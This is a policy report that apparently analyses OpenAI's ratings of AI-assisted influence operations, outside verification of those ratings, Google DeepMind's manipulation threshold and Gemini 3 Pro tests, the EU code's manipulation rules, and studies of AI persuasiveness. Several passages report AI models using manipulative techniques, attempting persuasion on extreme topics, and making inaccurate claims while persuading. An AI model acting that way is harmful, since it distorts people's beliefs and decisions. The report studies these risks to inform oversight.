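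Engagement figures are also easy to fake. "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation, attacked a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party and spread a false sexual accusation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, and tweets from its main X account typically got about 10,000 views. But OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments about Baloch for a video that displayed only 199 comments, so they had probably written most of the visible discussion themselves. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three, assuming the likes and views were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if further evidence suggested they weren't.

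OpenAI was stricter with "High Five", an operation connected to a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. The company ran five TikTok channels praising President Ferdinand Marcos, each with 6,000 to 12,000 followers, and at least one video had over a million views. OpenAI warned that these figures might be inflated too, and chose Category Two. It had good reason to be cautious in both cases, but it assumed the engagement was real only for the other operation. If it had made the same assumption for both, it might well have put them in the same category.

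The line between Category One and Category Two is also loose. OpenAI put all four 2024 operations that touched on elections in Category Two. One of them, a Rwandan network, should have been in Category One, because it posted its comments only on X and mostly drew few or no reactions. This case matters little by itself, but OpenAI's criteria for Category Two matter because 13 of the 22 operations are in that category.

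Some activity can't be rated. The operators of "VAGue Focus", who were probably in China, posed as journalists and analysts on nine X accounts. They also used ChatGPT to translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI rated the public activity a low Two in *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) but said it had too little evidence to assess the rest. Buying a classified document would have been a serious success for the operators, but it would not have changed the public rating.

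### The model's share of the result

The ratings describe whole operations, but the model often did only part of the work. In the Burke Institute case, the operators used ChatGPT only for promotion. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, a Slavic-language speaker seems to have written some of the website's material, which was then machine-translated.

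An even clearer example comes from the October 2024 report, in which the deceptive activity with the most reach on social media was the "troll" hoax, which was about AI use but did not itself use AI.

To find out what AI added, an investigator would have to know how the same operators would have done without it, and no rating includes that comparison. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, has given a general opinion. He told reporters in October 2025 that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WSFL's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. That is believable, but efficiency gains can still matter, because an operator who can make twice as many attempts at getting an article published may succeed more often without any new capability.

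The table also excludes operations that OpenAI missed and doesn't measure changes in opinion, so having two-thirds of its operations in the lowest categories doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI propaganda fails.

### An apparent rise in 2026

Of the 15 operations in the table that OpenAI first reported in 2024 and 2025, only Sneer Review is rated above Category Two, and that rating is conditional. Six of the seven first reported in 2026 are rated above Category Two. If the 22 operations were a random sample and nothing had changed between the two periods, the chance of at least six of the seven higher ratings falling in 2026 would be less than one in a thousand. Something probably did change, though not necessarily the operators.

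OpenAI may have become more selective about what it publishes. It called the cases in its October 2024 report a sample of the more than 20 operations and networks, including hackers, that it had disrupted that year. In June 2025 it rated six influence operations in one report. In August 2026 it published one case by itself, and in October it published two. A company that writes up fewer cases is likely to choose the more interesting ones, such as an operation with a fake think tank rather than another batch of ignored comments. Operations that post ignored comments may therefore be as common as before, even if OpenAI publishes fewer of them.

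It may also be applying the scale more generously. The Category Four ratings for Trolling Stone and No Bell, for example, depend on news websites that Nimmo's definition may exclude. But moving both down to Category Two would still leave four of the seven operations from 2026 above Category Two, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Seven cases chosen by the company that caught the operators can't establish that operators have moved from posting on accounts nobody follows to placing their work in front of other people's readers. Such a shift would be worrying, and No Bell and Bogus Bylines both used the second method, but the Chinese operators in Latin America were already using it by February 2025.

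OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many influence operations it banned each quarter and how many it put in each category, including those not interesting enough for a case study.

### Two campaigns against American technology

Independent checks matter most for OpenAI's June 2026 report on China, because the operators were attacking OpenAI and its industry.

The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments arguing that ordinary households were paying for AI. The source material was a regional newspaper's reporting on a power grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what generators earn for being available at times of peak demand. Fake accounts posted the results on X alongside links to genuine news stories.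 One of the hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

The same ChatGPT users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write personal attacks on him. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, they drafted messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. It targeted one person with an audience, so it would register on the Breakout Scale only if he acted on the messages.

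One of the operators' work reports set out a careful plan for Facebook, with believable everyday personas, backup accounts, paid advertising and repeated tests of topics and formats. OpenAI showed no Facebook posts resulting from this plan. Either the operators hadn't started, or OpenAI didn't find the results.

Tech and Tariffs was a separate cluster. Its operators used terms common in China's public security system, and one of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they worked for. The operators requested short comments in bulk and cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) describes one cartoon in which Trump swings a mallet at a wall representing the "global future". Other content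 was in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and some of it repeated antisemitic claims about who controls public opinion.

OpenAI also connected this campaign to a group of X accounts that claimed, beginning in late 2025, that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models had written none of those posts, so the company had to rely on public evidence, as any outside researcher would. Accounts in the group reposted and amplified the campaign's posts, and accounts from the group and the campaign once quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet appeared fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

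This is decent circumstantial evidence that the same people ran both groups. OpenAI's argument from timing is weaker. OpenAI notes that the data-theft posts followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI an industrial priority, and coincided with a new American tariff threat. But relations between the two countries were tense for most of 2025, so almost any date would have been close to some similar event.

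### Which ratings OpenAI gave

Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) rates the activity a One and reports little or no visible engagement on most posts and no sign that the data-theft claims had spread beyond X. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) has no rating or section on impact. The full report doesn't rate that campaign separately either, but it does say that OpenAI found no meaningful breakout.

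CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", but OpenAI's own pages contain only the One, so the table leaves out this Two. It may have come from OpenAI's briefing for reporters. It would fit Data Center Bandwagon, since OpenAI describes that campaign as active on several platforms and found no breakout. Including it would bring Category Two to 14 operations and the total to 23.

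OpenAI published no view or follower counts for either campaign, so their ratings are harder to check than the one for Stop News. Readers could see that Stop News had 172 followers and decide whether a rating of Two was reasonable.

### OpenAI's two interests

CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't neutral, because it has been raising money to build data centers in the United States. In the June report, the company calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. A reader who learns that Chinese operators are campaigning against data centers might conclude that people who oppose one in their neighborhood are repeating Chinese propaganda. That would be unfair to many people, since HNGN notes recent polls in which Americans were about evenly divided on having data centers in their communities.

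Nimmo tried to prevent it by telling reporters that the debate already existed, that many people on both sides held their views sincerely, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation had succeeded. The low rating is also some evidence of good faith, because if OpenAI had wanted to blame China for local opposition to its buildings, reporting that the operation had reached a large audience would have helped more.

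But OpenAI also has an interest in low ratings, because they make the misuse of ChatGPT look harmless, and the company has chosen to rely on catching misuse after release. The June report serves both interests. It says that a Chinese operation also opposed data centers, and that OpenAI's product did almost no damage. Both findings are probably true, but because OpenAI would have wanted them, they need outside confirmation more than a report on an Argentinian cult leader, in which the company has less at stake.

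OpenAI's claim that the allegations of stolen user data are entirely false is very hard for outsiders to confirm. OpenAI is probably in a position to know, and identical complaints from a batch of new accounts with no followers are poor evidence of a breach. But OpenAI has published evidence only about the accounts, not about the security of its systems.

Independent evidence supports the idea that China would run such a campaign. In 2022 Spamouflage attacked Lynas, an Australian rare earths company that was planning a processing plant in Texas, and later targeted two North American competitors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, a security firm, both documented this. Their work makes OpenAI's account of the later campaign more believable but doesn't show who ran that campaign. The Chinese Embassy in Washington told reporters that it wasn't familiar with OpenAI's research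 and rejected what it called groundless attacks on China, but it didn't dispute any particular finding.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI usually publishes screenshots, some quotations and the names of any websites or personas involved. It gives fuller technical indicators to authorities and other companies. In October 2026 it didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned, as CNA notes. Outsiders can't see the prompts, so they generally have to trust OpenAI about who the users were and which texts came from its models.

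Outsiders can check what appeared in public if they know where to look. In the first Stop News case, OpenAI published four of the operation's web addresses, and later research by VIGINUM and others led it to lower the rating. The only corrected rating in the table came from this case, where outsiders had something specific to investigate.

Screenshots are much less useful. X had suspended the accounts that complained about stolen ChatGPT data, so a researcher testing the link to Tech and Tariffs would find most of the evidence gone. A list of account names, with archived copies of their posts, would solve this. Meta has published such files for some of the networks it removed, including Spamouflage in 2023, and OpenAI cited one of them when it compared the Takaichi campaign with Spamouflage.

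Outsiders have confirmed parts of several other cases. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had already identified some of the videos that "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese operation aimed partly at the Philippines, was sharing. According to OpenAI, the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently noticed the operation's accounts. NBC News traced some of the Bogus Bylines articles to a British publication that OpenAI hadn't named. These findings support OpenAI's claims that the operations existed and published the material it described. They provide little evidence of who ran the operations, and none of whether the cases are typical.

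Researchers used to have better access to social media data. Twitter began publishing archives of posts from state-backed operations in 2018. In 2022 it set up a program to share such data with vetted researchers, but the program stalled after Elon Musk bought the company that year. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many universities used to follow how posts spread. No AI developer seems to have set up anything equivalent for prompts. Privacy is an obstacle, because an innocent user's conversation might end up in the archive, but this concern applies less to accounts that a company has already investigated and banned.

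Other companies could check more than universities can. With Storm-2035, for example, Meta could link OpenAI's findings to an older Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Google is in the best position to check, since it owns both the Gemini models and YouTube. It presumably knows roughly how many of the 255,000 views on the Stop News channel came from real people. With that number, OpenAI could have rated the operation on its actual audience.

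Google and Microsoft also publish findings, but these are hard to compare with OpenAI's ratings. In January 2025 Google reported that influence operators used Gemini for research, translation and drafting, with Iranian operators the heaviest users, and that it had seen productivity gains rather than new capabilities. This agrees with OpenAI's view of how operators use models, but it doesn't measure how many people they reached. Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. This count measures output, which can double while the audience stays close to zero. The count can also rise because Microsoft got better at spotting AI content.

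The most direct check would be for OpenAI to show an outside team, under a confidentiality agreement, the evidence on a random sample of the operations it banned. The team would rate each operation without knowing OpenAI's rating, then publish how often its ratings matched OpenAI's. Random sampling would prevent OpenAI from choosing which cases were checked, and blind rating would show whether different raters tend to give operations such as Sneer Review and High Five the same rating. In 2023, OpenAI planned outside audits of its persuasion scores, but it doesn't appear to have arranged any for the operation ratings.

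## Developers and rules that kept a manipulation threshold

Even an accurate rating only describes what operators did with existing models, so it can't show whether the next model will be better at changing people's minds. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, still tests for that ability before release, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for other leading developers to do the same.

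### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The threshold is one of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if interacting with it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified. These changes must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

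This definition covers what happens while people interact with the model. It fits the service that let Claude reply to strangers, but probably not the Iranian articles that readers found in small magazines. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially" or "severe", so Google DeepMind has a lot of room to decide whether a model qualifies. The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change a good deal.

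The company also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the level, so that a model is less likely to pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the level and writes a response plan. The plan usually includes more safeguards. It can also include moving the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level.

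If a model reaches the level itself, Google DeepMind has to build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and verifying users, and then test how well they work. It also has to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body has to accept before the company releases the model to the public. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind treats monitoring as a safeguard against manipulation, but it has to show before release that its safeguards are good enough for the particular model.

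Google DeepMind recommends less protection against weight theft for manipulative models than for models that automate AI research, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI used similar points to justify having no threshold. They seem to support Google DeepMind's conclusion better, since slow harm may justify lighter precautions but doesn't justify skipping the test for the capability.

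One weakness of the framework is that Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. The theory is that another manipulative model adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. This makes sense for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, faults the framework for not specifying who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts would take part. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm in some risk areas, but not for manipulation. A model that only made influence operations of the usual size more effective therefore probably wouldn't reach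 any threshold.

### Testing Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model against its manipulation threshold. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. In one group, 421 people discussed an assigned topic with a Gemini model. Researchers instructed the model to push them toward a particular position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

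Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures. It didn't do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results weren't near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the level.

The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence than it sounds. If about 420 people talked to each model and half of them changed their minds, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points between the models would not have been statistically significant. If each new model were 3 points more persuasive than the last, a test of this size would probably miss each increase. A developer could avoid this by recruiting more people or comparing each model with one from several generations earlier.

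A separate automated test counted how often the models tried manipulative techniques, whether or not the techniques worked. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and it relies mainly on effectiveness to decide whether a model has reached the level.

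Outside testers got mixed results. One group sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had become more willing to attempt persuasion on extreme topics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models had improved. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things. Google DeepMind's model had become worse at refusing even though the company had a persuasion threshold, while OpenAI's refused well without one. A threshold for ability doesn't make a model refuse, so developers need to work on both.

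In March 2026 the company published a larger set of results. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some tested whether a model could influence simulated investments, and others tested whether it could change which dietary supplements people preferred. The model was least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another.

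A single persuasion score, like the one OpenAI planned in 2023, could therefore be misleading, because a model that is harmless when discussing vitamins might be dangerous when discussing money. King also cautions that behavior in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it. But the company released all the materials needed to run the studies, so developers that find manipulation hard to test for can build on those.

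### What the EU code requires

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted online by the Future of Life Institute, contains the rules for the most advanced models. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets can be large populations or a few high-stakes decision-makers. The definition specifically mentions extended conversations and people who can't reasonably detect the influence.

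Measure 4.1 requires signatories to have capability tiers for manipulation. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, but only for risks outside the four that the code names, and manipulation is one of those four.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seems to read the code the same way. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, always includes manipulation among the risks to assess and calls for tiers for each risk.

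OpenAI has signed the code, but its Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation. On a plain reading, this doesn't satisfy Measure 4.1. OpenAI might have tiers that the public hasn't seen, because signatories give the full text of their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary. That would be odd, though, since OpenAI published its tiers for the other three risks. A developer can also try to show that it complies with the AI Act without following the code, but then it can't rely on the code as proof.

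Monitoring alone doesn't satisfy the code either. For each of the four risks, the signatory must evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI's suggestion that monitoring may suit manipulation better than testing before release conflicts with this part of the code too. The code has a lighter procedure for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, but this doesn't help with a model that is more persuasive than its predecessors.

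The code leaves developers to decide how persuasive a model has to be before the risk is unacceptable, which is the most difficult decision. A signatory could set its tiers very high and keep releasing models. But it couldn't easily reuse OpenAI's old "country-wide change agent" as a tier, because tiers must be measurable. It must also use state-of-the-art evaluations, and now that Google DeepMind has published its method, a few multiple-choice questions about persuasion would be hard to defend as state of the art.

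The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission doesn't appear to have said since then whether a signatory can go without manipulation tiers. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so its silence doesn't mean it approves.

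### How persuasive models have become

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, have run the largest experiments on this question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. Compared with a control group, a conversation moved opinion by about 9.4 points under the average condition and by 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of methods.

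The researchers found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but the extra training mattered more than size. With that training, a small open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters roughly matched GPT-4o. CopyCop probably ran a model of the same size on its own server.

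The persuasive models changed people's minds mainly by presenting a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

In the second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert human persuaders. The study covers four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts were less persuasive than the AI systems even though they could choose their issues and research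 them beforehand, had hours of live practice, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

Speed explains much of the gap between the AI and the experts. A model can produce a long, detailed reply almost at once, while a person needs time to type. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speeds and message lengths, the experts could match it after coaching. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children. Because the donations were real, the results are harder to dismiss as people telling researchers what they want to hear.

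Both studies used text conversations with people who had agreed to take part and paid attention. An operator also has to find people willing to have the conversation, and neither study tested that step.

The results do weaken the evidence from older operations, because most of them never used the advantage the experiments found. A model that persuades by quickly answering objections with more information has little chance to do so in the short comments and articles those operations posted. Their low ratings therefore aren't evidence about what happens when a model talks to people at length.

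The 2025 study also means that developers shouldn't rely on a model's date or size to estimate how persuasive it is. A new model may be no more persuasive than the last, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 3 Pro, and an operator may make an old one much more persuasive with some training. Pre-release tests should therefore include a version that the developer has trained to persuade.

By June 2026, some models had also beaten skilled campaigners, which might have seemed a sensible threshold. The hypothetical developer in the first section, which held back any model that passed this threshold, would have had to hold back the systems in the preprint until it added safeguards.

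### Reach multiplied by persuasion

A simple formula helps to show when persuasiveness matters. An operation's total effect is the number of people it reaches, multiplied by the average change in each person's opinion:

total effect = people reached × average shift per person

The table's unit is one person moved by one point on a 100-point scale. The figures for posts are based on the most and least viewed tweets from OpenAI's "Fish Food" case, assuming that each view comes from a different person and that a tweet moves its reader by 0.1 points. Nobody has measured that shift, and 0.1 may well be too high.

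For conversations, it uses the commercial service that used Claude to run its accounts. It assumes that the service engaged with 20,000 real accounts and had a proper conversation with one in ten of them. The shifts of 9.4 and 15.9 points come from the 2025 experiments.

| Case | People reached | Average shift (points) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet on the small account | 57 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
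| Tweet on the large account | 150,000 | 0.1 | 15,000 |
| Tweet on the large account, twice as persuasive | 150,000 | 0.2 | 30,000 |
| Conversations, average laboratory effect | 2,000 | 9.4 | 18,800 |
| Conversations, strongest laboratory effect | 2,000 | 15.9 | 31,800 |
| Conversations, a tenth of the average laboratory effect | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1,880 |

For the tweets, reach affects the total far more than persuasiveness does. Doubling the persuasiveness doubles the total, but posting the same text from the large account multiplies it by more than 2,600. To match the large account, the tweet on the small account would have to move each reader by 263 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible.

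Persuasiveness matters much more in conversations. An operator would need about 1,600 conversations at the average laboratory effect to match the large account's tweet, and about 940 at the strongest. Each person reached would also move more. A voter who moves by a tenth of a point will almost certainly vote the same way, while one who moves by 16 points might not. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because 150,000 tiny changes and 940 large ones give the same total.

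The last row of the table is probably more realistic than the two above it, because people online aren't paid to have the conversation, as study participants are. At a tenth of the laboratory effect, the operator would need about 16,000 conversations to match the tweet. That would be very expensive with human staff, but a model might do it cheaply if the operator could keep that many accounts open.

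The two factors aren't independent either, because better writing can increase reach. Suppose an operator sends editors 100 articles, and having a model edit them first raises the number accepted from 5 to 20. The operation's reach would roughly quadruple even if readers found the articles no more convincing. Something like this may have happened with the fake journalists of Bogus Bylines. Readers may also share persuasive posts more often. A study that holds reach constant would miss both effects.

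The formula also doesn't work for operations that target a few powerful people. If a model persuades one minister to make a decision, its reach is one person. The EU definition includes high-stakes decision-makers, so a developer that follows the code can't treat a small audience as proof of low risk.

### The case against a gate

Opponents of a persuasion threshold can point out that nobody has shown where the danger begins. A developer can at least describe what it would mean for a model to help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody has similarly described how many points of opinion change would threaten an election, and King's results suggest that the number would differ by subject. Even Google DeepMind says the research is at an early stage.

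The June 2026 preprint strengthens this objection. Models can already out-persuade professionals in text, and there is no public sign that this has led to disaster. A threshold that blocked such models would have had a real downside and, so far, no obvious benefit.

Persuasion is also useful. The model that outperformed the canvassers was raising money for children, and doctors want to persuade patients to take their medicine. The 2025 experiments suggest that models persuade largely by giving people information, which is how most people think persuasion should work. King distinguishes between rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, and manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses. But one model can do both, and measuring how far opinions move doesn't show which it used.

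These are good arguments against refusing to release any model that out-persuades experts, but much weaker ones against a threshold that triggers further tests and safeguards. Cyber capabilities also have many legitimate users, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for them. A charity could still use a highly persuasive model if the developer checked who its customers were before letting them automate thousands of conversations.

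Monitoring also lacks an agreed danger level. Nobody has settled how much reach is too much, or how quickly a provider should find an operation. Developers could start with a rough threshold and revise it as they learn. Cost isn't a serious obstacle to testing, since a study with 610 participants is cheap compared with training a leading model.

### Combining tests and enforcement

A developer can both test a model before release and investigate misuse afterward. OpenAI's 2023 plan already counted observed political misuse toward its persuasion score, and the EU code connects the two more firmly. Under the code, a signatory must repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss and a material change in how people use the model. Incidents involving a similar model count too, so a case that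 Anthropic uncovered could oblige OpenAI to reassess its own model.

Most influence operations may not count as serious incidents under the code, whose reporting deadlines cover deaths, damage to infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and other grave harms. A provider could still choose to treat an operation as a near miss or a change in use. The code also requires signatories, with some exceptions, to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, which involves a new assessment even if nobody has reported an incident.

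Google DeepMind can similarly use information from monitoring to revise the safety case for a model that has reached a threshold, and important revisions go back to the internal body that approved the release. The company may also require weaker or stronger safeguards depending on how often people have tried to misuse models at that level. This is a reasonable use of disruption reports, because the evidence comes from models with the same ability. The first model to reach the manipulation level would have no such record, so the developer would have to rely on its tests.

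Staged access is another option in the EU code. A developer gives a model to vetted users first and opens it to more people if monitoring finds no problem. For manipulation, it would make sense to restrict automated conversations with large numbers of strangers but not ordinary writing. METR's template includes a similar measure for cyberattacks, requiring identity checks before users get access to a model's advanced offensive abilities.

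None of these documents specifies which influence operations should trigger a response. The following sketch, written for this report, shows what a developer could commit to in advance.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Real users answer an operation's accounts much more often after it switches to a newer model | Repeats its persuasion tests on that model, set up the way the operators used it |
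| Text from the model appears in an operation that reaches Category Four or higher | Investigates whether the writing helped the operation get published or shared |
| An operator uses the model to run many personas automatically | Limits automated messaging to verified customers until it has finished new tests |
| Six months pass without any of these | Repeats the tests anyway, because its investigators may have missed something |

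The first three rows depend on the provider noticing the operation, so they don't help with campaigns like the Zurich experiment or with operators who run open-weight models themselves.

A provider that follows these rules would also have a reason not to search hard for influence operations, because each one it found could lead to more tests and fewer customers. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. An outside team could then run the persuasion tests on its own schedule, even if the provider had reported no operations.
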